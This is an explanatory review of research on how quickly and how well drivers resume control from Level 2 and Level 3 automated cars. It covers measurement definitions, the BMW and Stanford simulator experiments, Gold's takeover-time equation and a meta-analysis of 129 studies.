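# How quickly and how well drivers take back control from automated cars

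## What a takeover is and how it is measured

A takeover is the transfer of driving from an automated system back to the person in the driver's seat. Some takeovers are for convenience, such as when a driver switches the system off to leave the motorway. Others are urgent because the car has encountered something it cannot handle. Research on takeovers began to grow steeply around 2010, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Much of it examines how many seconds people need to resume driving and how safely they drive afterwards.

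### Level 2 and Level 3

How a takeover begins depends on the car's level of automation. The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can do all of it anywhere.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed but recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver must therefore watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a request. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as dense motorway traffic, and the driver may look away. SAE International's standard calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise the car but must be fit to drive and must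 respond to a request to take over. They should also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, with or without a request. The standard distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a telephone ring, which a person can do without watching the telephone.

SAE International calls the request for the driver to take over a "request to intervene", UN rules use "transition demand", and experimenters mostly write "takeover request". A Level 3 car goes on driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 2 system may switch off at once, according to *Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a two-part technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A Level 2 system may also reach its limits without making a request, which ISO calls a silent failure or silent limit. ISO gives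 the example of a car that follows invalid lane markings through roadworks. Because the system has not recognised the problem, only a driver who is watching can catch it.

If a Level 3 driver does not respond, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a slow stop. SAE International does not require this ability until Level 4, where the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop whenever necessary.

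A level of automation describes the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who reads messages while driving a Level 2 car is still its driver and is being negligent. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment. But it can cause a disengagement, the moment when automated control ends, as can the driver or the automated system.

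### The course of a takeover

For example, a Level 3 car might be in the right-hand lane of a motorway, with the driver reading on a phone, when it detects roadworks that close the lane ahead. ISO classes this as a mid-term limit, meaning that the car has some warning, but less than for a planned exit, which it can announce well in advance. The car then sounds a tone and lights up an icon.

Suppose an automated car asks a driver who is looking at a phone to take over before a lane closure. Researchers with an eye tracker record the driver's first eye movement away from the phone as the gaze reaction, and the first look at the road a moment later as the road fixation. The driver then puts their hands back on the wheel or a foot on the pedal. They now look ready but may still know very little about the traffic. They have to work out why the request came, how far away the closure is and whether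 the next lane is free. A glance in the side mirror is one visible sign of this work. Researchers cannot observe the decision itself, so they infer it from the first deliberate turn of the wheel or press on the brake. The driver then changes lanes or stops, and makes small corrections until the car again holds its lane and speed steadily.

In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, a review of 71 papers, Cao, Zhou and colleagues divide this sequence into orientation, initiation and execution. The stages usually happen in that order, but not always. A driver can have both hands on the wheel while still looking at the phone, and can begin to brake before deciding whether to change lanes. Physical readiness is separate from situation awareness, which is the driver's grasp of what surrounds the car and what is about to happen. Much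 of the disagreement over how to measure a takeover is about which of the two should count.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The measure of takeover time most useful for safety runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Researchers commonly count steering or braking as deliberate once the steering wheel angle has changed by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10 percent of its travel, whichever comes first. Both figures come from *Take over!*, a 2013 simulator experiment in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues reasoned that smaller steering movements only steady the car and that lighter braking hardly slows it.

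Other researchers end the measurement at different points. The ISO definition of takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving", which Liang and colleagues find is read in the literature as either the moment the driver physically returns to the controls or the first conscious input. They adopt the second reading because they consider the return of the hands closer to a reflex. Cao and colleagues list ten different end points from ten studies, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake thresholds from 0.036 to 10 percent. In *DeepTake* (2020), a project on predicting how drivers will respond, takeover time ends when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel at the same time. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), takeover time ends only when the steering first becomes stable and stays stable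 for 1.5 seconds.

An invented driver shows how much this matters. The times below all belong to one person in one takeover, counted from the request.

| Event that stops the clock | Time for the invented driver |
|---|---|
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.3 s |
| Driver presses the takeover buttons | 1.7 s |
| Wheel turns by 0.25 degrees | 1.9 s |
| Wheel turns by 2 degrees | 2.4 s |
| Wheel turns by 10 degrees | 2.9 s |
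| Steering becomes stable | 6.0 s |

Suppose one laboratory tests a warning tone and reports a takeover time of 1.3 seconds, while another tests a vibrating seat and reports 6.0 seconds. The whole difference could come from how they define takeover time, if the first measures until the driver touches the wheel and the second until the driver steers steadily. No simple correction removes this difference, because the time between those two points varies with the driver and the situation.

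The start of a takeover is easier to define in Level 3 experiments, which almost always measure from the takeover request. A Level 2 car that fails silently issues no request, so timing has to start at a critical event, such as the moment the car begins to drift out of its lane. The measured time then includes the time the driver takes to notice the problem, so a three-second takeover in Level 2 is not directly comparable to one in Level 3.

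Researchers also use the same term for different intervals. Cao and colleagues found that "reaction time" meant the interval up to the first manoeuvre in one study and the interval up to hands on the wheel in another. Before comparing two figures, a reader has to check which interval each researcher timed.

### The time budget, in seconds and in metres

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car would reach the obstacle, or the limit of what the system can handle, if it kept its lane and speed. It depends on the situation and the car, unlike takeover time, which measures the driver's response. Multiplying the budget by the car's speed gives the distance to the obstacle or limit at the moment of the request. At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a budget of five seconds is about 167 m and one of seven seconds is about 233 m.

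| Speed | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 120 km/h | 167 m | 233 m | 333 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 253 m | 361 m |

The table can also be read in reverse, from distance to time. A car can warn of an unexpected obstacle only after its sensors detect it. If they recognise a stationary vehicle at 167 m, the driver has ten seconds at 60 km/h and five at 120 km/h. A longer time budget for such obstacles therefore requires longer-range sensors or a lower speed.

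After the first input, the driver has the rest of the time budget to complete the manoeuvre. If the budget is seven seconds, a driver at 120 km/h who first touches the brake after 2.5 seconds has 150 m left and can stop in that distance with a constant deceleration of 3.7 m/s². With a budget of five seconds, only 83 m remain and the driver needs 6.7 m/s², which is hard braking. (The required deceleration is the speed squared, divided by twice the distance.) The shorter budget nearly doubles the required deceleration, even though the driver reacts just as quickly. In practice, many systems begin to slow the car when they issue the request, which gives the driver more time than the nominal budget.

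### Measuring takeover quality

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver steers, brakes and checks traffic after resuming control. No single number captures it.

Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if speed and course stay the same. It equals the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A car 100 m from a stationary barrier at 120 km/h has a time to collision of three seconds. Researchers usually report the minimum value between the takeover request and the end of the evasive manoeuvre, and treat a higher minimum as safer. Liang and colleagues relay the objection that drivers often achieve a high minimum by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. Abrupt braking can also endanger people behind the car, a risk that time to collision with the obstacle in front does not measure.

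Peak acceleration covers some of this gap. Experimenters record the hardest braking and the strongest sideways acceleration, and often combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. Braking at 6 m/s² while swerving at 5 m/s² gives about 7.8 m/s². Combining them makes sense because braking and cornering use the same tyre grip, and a car near the limit of that grip becomes unstable. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) cites an earlier criterion under which a takeover is unsatisfactory above 11 m/s². That is more than the acceleration of gravity, so a takeover can meet the criterion and still frighten the passengers. Some researchers also measure smoothness using jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

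The most common measure of lane keeping in the papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed is the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane, which reflects how much the car weaves. It suits takeovers in which the driver should stay in lane, since a deliberate lane change would inflate it. Mirror and shoulder checks show whether the driver looked before changing lanes, although an eye tracker records only where the eyes pointed, not what the driver took in. Crashes are the plainest measure but a coarse one, because a driver who misses a barrier by half a metre scores the same as one who never came close.

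Results also depend on the period over which researchers measure. *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) measures from the takeover request to the end of the lane change when there is an obstacle ahead. When there is none, it continues until the driver switches the automation back on. The longer window includes more ordinary driving, which dilutes an average, and it gives a peak more time to occur. Not all studies separate quality from speed. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) uses reaction time as the measure of takeover quality in one of its two experiments.

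That choice hides the most important case, a takeover that is fast but bad. In the roadworks example, suppose the time budget is seven seconds at 120 km/h and another car is approaching in the next lane. One driver looks up, sees the barrier and steers sharply into the next lane after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror. The approaching car has to brake hard to avoid a collision. A second driver looks up, checks the mirror, sees the other car, begins to brake gently after three seconds, lets the car pass and then changes lanes. The first driver's takeover time is half the second's. The first driver probably also has the better minimum time to collision with the barrier, having left the lane more than five seconds before reaching it. Only the missing mirror check, the sideways acceleration and the near miss show that the first takeover was worse, and the near miss would not have happened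 in an experiment with an empty next lane.

### Simulators, test tracks and Wizard-of-Oz cars

Each kind of experiment can record only part of a takeover. The experimental design part of ISO's report describes a "realism-to-safety trade-off" between test environments.

In a driving simulator, the experimenter can present the same hazard at the same instant to every participant and can let them crash. Gold and colleagues' simulator, a full car body on a moving base, recorded control inputs, hand contact with the wheel and all the driving data, while cameras and a head-mounted eye tracker followed the driver. A simulator can therefore supply every measure described above. However, Gold and colleagues warn that simulated accelerations may differ from real ones, and participants know that nothing can hurt them, which may change how long they keep reading and how hard they brake. Virtual-reality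 headsets, a variant of the simulator, have the same limitations.

On a test track, the car, tyres and deceleration are real, so peak braking and sideways acceleration can be interpreted directly. The experimenter still controls the scene and can use a soft dummy as the obstacle. Dense, unpredictable traffic is harder to stage, so it is harder to test whether a driver would check for a car in the next lane.

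A Wizard-of-Oz car seems to drive itself on real roads, but it is driven by a person whom the participant cannot see or does not notice. This lets researchers study Level 3 behaviour without a working Level 3 system, in real traffic and with participants who believe the car is in charge. The method is good at capturing participants' condition. *Coordination of Takeover Maneuvers in Highly Automated Driving Considering Driver Availability* used it to follow their sensory, motor and emotional state through a takeover. It can also time their eye and hand movements, but it can measure their steering and braking afterwards only if their wheel and pedals really take control when the hidden driver lets go. Because researchers may not stage a likely collision on a public road, these takeovers are mostly calm and reveal little about how drivers respond when they have five seconds and a blocked lane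 ahead.

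## Five or seven seconds: the 2013 BMW simulator experiment

In 2013 Gold and colleagues used a BMW simulator to find out how much warning drivers who are not watching the road need to take over from a Level 3 car before it reaches an obstacle.

An earlier simulator experiment compared time budgets of four, six and eight seconds. The success rate differed significantly from that of people driving manually at four and six seconds but not at eight, according to Gold's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*. But that experiment scored each takeover only as a success or a failure. The 2013 experiment tested five and seven seconds, and also recorded how hard drivers braked and swerved and where they looked.

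### The drive and the hidden crash

Thirty-two BMW employees, 24 of them men, drove with automation. Their mean age was 27.6. Half had five seconds to take back control and half had seven. In a practice drive, they learned to switch the automation on and off and to recognize the takeover request, a tone with an icon in the instrument cluster. Each then went through one measured takeover. Gold and colleagues tested each driver with only one of the two time limits because drivers improve with practice.

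The test drive followed a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told participants that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it issued a request. To keep their eyes off the road, participants did the Surrogate Reference Task, a standard laboratory task of finding the larger circle on a screen of similar ones. Half used a handheld tablet and half used a screen in the centre console, which made no significant difference. They worked for 30 seconds at a time with one-minute breaks, and a graph of their score encouraged them to keep trying.

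The request came after about 14 minutes on average, while the driver was busy with the task. At that moment a vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing crashed vehicles in the right lane. The driver could stop or move into the middle lane, which Gold and colleagues had kept free of other traffic. The automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked.

Another 17 employees drove the same route manually, without a tablet or a warning sound. Their time budget began when the vehicle ahead moved aside, five or seven seconds before the crash site.

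Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers from the automated group because the eye tracker showed that they had been paying attention to the road. That left 15 drivers with five seconds and 13 with seven. The manual group lost four people to simulator sickness and technical problems, leaving five drivers with five seconds and eight with seven.

### Later reactions, gentler manoeuvres

The automated drivers reacted as follows.

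| Mean time from the takeover request | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |

The last row comes from a companion paper by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*. The row uses whichever input each driver made first, so its mean can be lower than the means for braking and steering.

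Drivers given seven seconds reacted later at every step than drivers given five, and most of the delay came after their hands reached the wheel. They took about 1.1 seconds from touching the wheel to their first input, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the five-second group, and seem to have used the extra time to decide what to do. They also first looked at the road 0.2 seconds later, which is harder to explain because neither group could yet see how far away the crash was. That delay may be due to chance or to something the drivers learned in the practice drive.

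Drivers taking over from automation had an average combined peak acceleration of 6.81 m/s² with five seconds and 5.67 m/s² with seven, compared with 2.89 and 1.78 m/s² for manual drivers. More than half of them braked, while the manual drivers hardly touched the brake and steered around the crash.

Three of the 15 drivers given five seconds either came to a full stop although the middle lane was free or swerved right onto the hard shoulder, neither of which the situation required. Two manual drivers given seven seconds crossed to the far left lane, as far from the crash as they could get.

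Drivers who changed lanes after taking over from the automation often looked in the side mirror and used the indicator. But only a minority in either the five-second or the seven-second group looked over their shoulder into the blind spot, and the five-second group did so less. Gold and colleagues conclude that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups. They could not measure these glances in the manual drivers, who wore no eye tracker.

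### Why seven seconds did not match manual driving

Drivers given seven seconds used some of the extra time to decide what to do. They began to steer or brake 0.79 seconds later than drivers given five seconds, but still had 4.11 seconds left, compared with 2.90. They could therefore manoeuvre more gently. To stop in the remaining distance, they needed a constant deceleration of 4.1 m/s², compared with 5.7 m/s² for the five-second group.

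Gold and colleagues interpret braking as a sign that a driver is short of time. A driver who cannot yet tell whether the next lane is free can brake to gain time to check. Drivers who have watched the road all along rarely need to do this.

Lack of time does not explain the whole gap, however. Manual drivers in the five-second condition made their first input after an average of 1.23 seconds, excluding one who acted before the crash came into view. That left them 3.77 seconds, less than the automated drivers had left with a seven-second budget, yet their peak acceleration was only about half as high. The group was tiny, but the likely reason is situation awareness. The manual drivers had been following the traffic before the hazard appeared, whereas a person looking up from a tablet has to work out the traffic situation from scratch.

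The companion experiment by Gold and colleagues suggests that a brief look at the road does not close this gap. In the same simulator, an automated car prompted its driver to start monitoring, effectively switching from Level 3 to Level 2. Two seconds later, a pedestrian or a rolling trailer began to enter the lane four seconds ahead of the car. Drivers who intervened did so after 2.11 seconds on average, compared with 1.70 seconds for manual drivers. In 12 of 53 cases, the drivers of the automated car did nothing, and some of them had expected the car to deal with the danger. Every manual driver in the analysis changed lanes.

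### How far the result carries

It is fairly solid that drivers react later when they have more time. Mean braking times differed by a full second, more than the standard deviation in either group. It is less certain that they also drive better. Peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the two automated groups (p = 0.419), and the standard deviations of 3.29 and 3.94 m/s² imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from about 4 m/s² in favour of the longer time budget to 1.7 m/s² against it. The evidence for better takeovers therefore comes mainly from the drivers' braking, paths and mirror checks, for which Gold and colleagues report no significance tests.

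The contrast with manual driving is stronger. Automated drivers had significantly higher peak accelerations at both time budgets, despite the small groups. The manual drivers heard no warning sound, but this does not weaken the result, because a warning would probably have made them faster still and widened the gap. A more serious problem is that they also had no tablet. The experiment therefore compared distracted people in an automated car with attentive people driving manually, and it cannot separate the effect of automation from that of distraction, though the combined effect is the relevant one for a Level 3 car.

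A later experiment in Gold's thesis partly fills both gaps. Its manual drivers heard the warning and did a memory task that left their eyes free. They still began their manoeuvre sooner than the drivers using automation, including those doing the same memory task.

The vehicle that hid the crash may have helped all the drivers, because it showed them one way out when it swerved into the middle lane. Gold's thesis acknowledges that people may follow such a vehicle. In *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, Gold and Bengler recommend making the obstacle appear suddenly in the simulation instead. This is less realistic, but it gives drivers the same information at the same moment, whether they are driving manually or using automation.

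The participants were also unusual. They worked for a car maker, were mostly young, and had already experienced a takeover in the practice drive. An owner whose car has driven itself without incident for months might be slower to take back control.

The simulator may also have affected the accelerations. Its moving base can reproduce only about 2.5 m/s², so a driver braking at 7 m/s² felt much less force than in a real car and may have braked harder as a result. Gold considers simulators well suited to comparing conditions but less suited to measuring absolute values. If so, the difference between manual and automated driving is more reliable than the figure of 5.67 m/s².

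### Two, five and eight seconds at Stanford

In 2015 a team at Stanford University tested a harsher handover, in which the simulated car announced "Emergency, automation off" and gave up control at the same moment. This is closer to the sudden disengagement of a Level 2 system than to a Level 3 takeover request. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) and was two, five or eight seconds from a bend where roadworks closed the right lane. Drivers had to move into the left lane and stay between two rows of traffic cones, with oncoming traffic beyond.

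The 27 participants in the first experiment had no other task, and most of them watched the road. Even so, three of the nine drivers given two seconds to take back control failed. One left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. All 18 drivers given five or eight seconds succeeded. The two-second group also steered much less steadily than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

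The team then repeated the test with 30 people who were watching a video. The results were similar. Few drivers given two seconds passed the roadworks safely, but most of those given five or eight seconds did.

These results seem more favorable to five seconds than those of the BMW experiment, but the two laboratories set different standards. The Stanford team mainly checked whether drivers stayed in their lane and steered steadily, and had no manual drivers for comparison. Gold and colleagues looked for hard braking and missing shoulder checks, which can occur even when a driver avoids the hazard. The Stanford groups were also small, so no failures among 18 drivers is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 percent.

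Speed matters too, because eight seconds at 72 km/h is about 160 m, roughly the distance that the BMW drivers had with five seconds. Some of the Stanford drivers with eight seconds could not yet see the roadworks and wondered why the automation had switched off. The eight-second group still rated their comfort highest, at 8.7 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for the five-second group and 3.2 for the two-second group.

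### Six experiments and an equation

The 2013 experiment was the first in a series that Gold used to build a statistical model of takeovers. Every experiment in the series took place on a simulated motorway with a stationary obstacle ahead.

| Experiment | Time budget | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s or 7 s | Effect of the time budget |
| 2 | 5 s, or about 5.5 s or 6.1 s with automatic braking | Effect of automatic braking |
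| 3 | 7 s | Visual task or memory task |
| 4 | 7 s | Effect of traffic density |
| 5 | 7.8 s | Comparison of four non-driving tasks |
| 6 | 7 s | Effect of age |

Experiment 6 is a second analysis of the drives in experiment 4, so there were only five sets of drives. The odd time budget in experiment 5 came from a software error. Gold had planned seven seconds, but the car travelled at 107 km/h while the speedometer showed 120.

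Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, present regression models based on 753 takeovers from this series. Regression estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome when several vary at once. Gold's thesis, which uses the same number of takeovers, gives this equation for takeover time in seconds:

T = 2.068 + 0.329 B − 0.147 (L − 1.936)² − 0.006 (D − 15.667)² − 0.571 ln R + 0.000212 (A − 46.235)²

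B is the time budget in seconds and L is the lane, numbered from 1 on the right to 3 on the left. D is the traffic density in vehicles per kilometre, R is the number of takeovers the driver has experienced, including the current one, and A is the driver's age in years.

According to the equation, each extra second of time budget delays the driver's first input by about a third of a second. Going from five to seven seconds delays it by 0.66 seconds, close to the 0.79 seconds in the 2013 experiment, which is part of the data. The remaining 1.34 of the two extra seconds are available for the manoeuvre.

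Traffic has a larger effect. With about 16 vehicles per kilometre, drivers take almost 1.5 seconds longer than on an empty road, because they have to work out whether there is a gap. In denser traffic they become faster again, probably because they see at once that they can't change lanes, and brake. The 2013 drivers had a free lane beside them, so drivers in ordinary traffic may take longer than they did. Drivers also get faster with practice, by about 0.4 seconds each time the number of takeovers they have experienced doubles.

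The equation explains 43 percent of the variation in takeover time, with a typical error of 0.8 seconds. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between people. In an earlier version of the model, allowing for each driver's tendency raised the explained share from 35 to 57 percent. The equation therefore predicts a group's average takeover time much better than an individual driver's.

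Drivers crashed in 35 of the 753 takeovers. In the model for crashes, the risk depended on traffic and practice, but the time budget surprisingly had no significant effect. Gold suggests that there were too few crashes to reveal one, and that the experiments had not tested every combination of the factors. For example, every driver with a five-second budget had been looking away from the road, and the most practised drivers all had 7.8 seconds. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the budget from those of distraction and practice.

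Gold and colleagues tested the models on 729 takeovers from five other simulator experiments, by what they call "mostly unrelated authors". But according to the thesis, Gold ran one of the five, and Lutz Lorenz, a co-author of the 2013 experiment, helped write up three of the others. The fifth, by researchers using a Daimler simulator, is the most independent test. Its drivers had only four to five seconds to respond, with dense traffic beside them. For that experiment, the thesis model predicted a mean braking time of 1.75 seconds and 22 crashes, and the measured results were 1.88 seconds and 25 crashes. Across all five experiments, the model predicted mean takeover time to within about 0.7 seconds. It predicted less reliably whether drivers would brake at all.

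The equation holds only for time budgets close to those in the data. Gold expects the benefit of extra time to level off above eight seconds, but the series included no budgets long enough to show where. It therefore cannot show whether the ten seconds that UN rules later gave drivers are enough.

### A test setting, not a safe minimum

By the time Gold completed the thesis, seven seconds had become a common time budget. Four of the five experiments after the first used it or were meant to, as did two in the validation set. With the time budget held constant, researchers could change the traffic, the task or the drivers' age and attribute the result to that change.

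Gold chose short time budgets to see what drivers can do under pressure. The expected range of sensors also played a part. The companion experiment used six seconds because that was the estimated range of future sensors. These reasons don't imply that seven seconds is enough for a safe takeover.

In 2013, the researchers who had first tested the seven-second budget reported that distracted drivers given that long to take over still performed worse than manual drivers. Gold and Bengler later cited that experiment, together with the earlier comparison of four, six and eight seconds, as evidence that visually distracted drivers need more than seven seconds.

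## From one second to twenty-five: what 129 studies show about takeover times

The BMW and Stanford experiments gave drivers at most eight seconds to take over before they reached a hazard. Many takeovers from a Level 3 car will be calmer, for instance when the car nears the end of the stretch of motorway where it can drive itself. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take when nothing is wrong and nobody hurries them. The drivers' times ranged from under two seconds to more than 25.

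### Takeovers without a deadline

Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a fixed-base simulator along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) in moderate traffic. On one drive they watched the automation work, and on another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a computer-generated voice and an icon prompted them either to resume control or to switch the automation back on, so each drive included about twelve takeovers. The researchers told the drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

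The results below come from Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017).

| Time from request to manual control | Watching the automation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 3.18 s |
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time. But the slowest response came from a driver whose only task was to watch the road. That driver may have missed the message or waited for a moment that felt safe.

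These times are not directly comparable with those from the BMW simulator, because the clock stopped at a different event. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) explain in *Transition to Manual* that the automation in the Southampton simulator switched off only when the driver pressed a button on a screen in the centre of the dashboard, so the measured time includes reaching for that screen.

When the voice announced that automation was available, drivers who had been steering took a median of 4.20 seconds to switch it on, and the slowest took 23.88. Without a deadline, people took almost as long to give up control as to take it back. Much of the 4.57-second takeover time was therefore probably spent listening to the message, choosing a moment and finding the button, and had little to do with drivers having lost track of the driving.

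In the thesis, Eriksson argues that engineers should not base routine handovers on experiments that simulate emergencies. A driver with very little warning may brake or swerve sharply, which is acceptable if it prevents a crash but a needless risk at every motorway exit. Eriksson also objects to designing for the median driver, because a warning that suits that driver is too short for half of all drivers. Designers of seats and controls normally try to accommodate 90 percent of the population.

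### An average of 520 averages

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest attempt to explain why takeover times differ so much. It is a meta-analysis, meaning it statistically combines the results of earlier studies. It covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, and only five of the experiments used a real car. Each experiment measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button.

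The experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers or experimental condition. These means average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Since each is an average, individual drivers varied even more. The longest comes from an experiment in which the car counted down 60 seconds to the handover. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, comes from drivers who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which situations researchers chose to test.

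It also mixes levels of automation. The 62 means from Level 2 experiments average 2.14 seconds, and the 458 from Level 3 or higher average 2.80.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. The within-study analysis compares two conditions of the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone, and averages the difference over all experiments that made the comparison. Because everything else stayed the same, the difference can be read as an effect of the condition.

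The between-study analysis covers all 520 means and correlates them with 18 features of the experiments, such as the drivers' age or the type of warning. It uses far more data, but can mislead when features occur together. For example, a takeover request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster within experiments, but across all studies, drivers who received a request took longer on average (2.75 seconds) than those who received none (2.40 seconds). This is probably because the experiments without a request were mostly about Level 2, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

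The last method, a mixed-effects regression, estimates the influence of several features at once and accounts for some laboratories recording longer times than others.

All three analyses give an experiment with 20 participants the same weight as one with 100. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weighting so that a few large experiments would not dominate the results, but it also gives small, noisy experiments more influence.

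### What makes drivers faster or slower

These are the main within-study effects.

| Comparison within the same experiment | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second instead of first takeover | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task with free hands instead of no task | +0.29 s |
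| Sound instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert without a task* | +1.19 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |

Each effect marked with an asterisk comes from five or fewer experiments, too few for the statistical test that Zhang and colleagues used to reach significance. Even if five experiments all point the same way, the probability that they would agree by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6 percent, just above the usual limit of 5 percent.

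Drivers took back control one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. This affects the overall average because 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had just practised and knew that another request was coming.

**Type of warning.** A dashboard icon works only if the driver looks at it. Drivers can hear a sound wherever they are looking, and a vibrating seat can alert someone who is busy watching or listening to something else. Refining a request that can already be heard or felt saves little time. Requests that indicate where the hazard is, and lights at the edge of the driver's vision, had almost no effect on mean takeover time. They may improve takeover quality, which the meta-analysis did not cover. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers is more promising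 than inventing new signals.

Drivers took about half a second longer to take over when there were other vehicles around, presumably because they had to check for a gap. But in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times fell by about 11 percent with each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic. They suggest that drivers are more attentive in heavy traffic.

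In Gold's equation, takeover time rises and then falls as traffic density increases, which may explain why the two results differ. An analysis that assumes a steady trend could find either a rise or a fall, depending on which densities the experiments included.

**Age.** Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but the six experiments that compared age groups showed no clear effect of age on takeover time. Some of these compared people in their early twenties with people of about 70. Across all experiments, groups with a higher mean age were slightly slower, but this may be because older participants took part in different kinds of experiments. Age also had no significant effect in the regression.

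Gold's equation also predicts almost no effect of age, with takeover times for a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old within 0.03 seconds of each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks. However, Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took longer and another in which they did not. Researchers have rarely tested people over 80, and older people who volunteer for simulator experiments may be fitter than most people their age.

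### Working through the regression

The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time. To get the mean time itself, one adds up the coefficients that apply to a situation and raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the sum. Zhang and colleagues' baseline is an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, in which the driver is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free and doesn't need to consider other traffic.

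| Feature of the situation | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.0620 |
| Level 3 or higher | +0.2850 |
| Request includes a sound | −0.2129 |
| Visual task | +0.0975 |
| High urgency | −0.4658 |
| **Sum** | **0.7658** |

The predicted time is e^0.7658, or 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device, the sum rises by 0.2310 to 0.9968, and the predicted time rises to 2.71 seconds. The table below shows how changing one feature of the baseline affects the prediction.

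| Change to the baseline | Predicted mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Handheld device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

High urgency generally means a time budget of up to eight seconds. Low urgency means at least 15 seconds, or no foreseeable risk of a collision.

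Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the times, so each feature changes the predicted time by a percentage. A handheld device adds 26 percent, which is 0.56 seconds in the urgent baseline case and 0.89 seconds when urgency is low. When urgency is low and the driver has both a handheld device and other traffic to consider, the prediction rises to 5.2 seconds, more than twice the baseline.

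The Level 2 figure suggests that drivers who are supposed to watch the road respond about half a second sooner. That is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Level 3 experiments also tended to have longer time budgets and more handheld tasks, and the regression may not fully separate these influences from the effect of automation level. In many Level 2 experiments, timing also started at a critical event instead of a takeover request.

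The regression leaves much of the variance in takeover times unexplained, and about 78 percent of what remains lies between experiments rather than between conditions of the same experiment. The baseline driver would take about 3.1 seconds in an experiment whose times are one standard deviation above the average, and 1.5 seconds in one whose times are one standard deviation below. Differences in how researchers define takeover time probably account for some of this variation. Driving speed, the loudness of the warning and how tired the drivers were may also contribute, but the regression doesn't include them.

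### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

Drivers with longer time budgets took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take back control. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lower motivation to respond quickly, rather than a lower ability to do so, a distinction the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for braking in ordinary driving. Drivers who have time to spare use it to check the mirrors, adjust their seat or work out what is happening.

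The averages fit this explanation. Mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when urgency was high, 3.03 when it was medium and 3.95 when it was low. The BMW drivers also responded later when they had seven seconds instead of five. At Southampton, where there was no deadline, even drivers watching the road took a median of more than four seconds.
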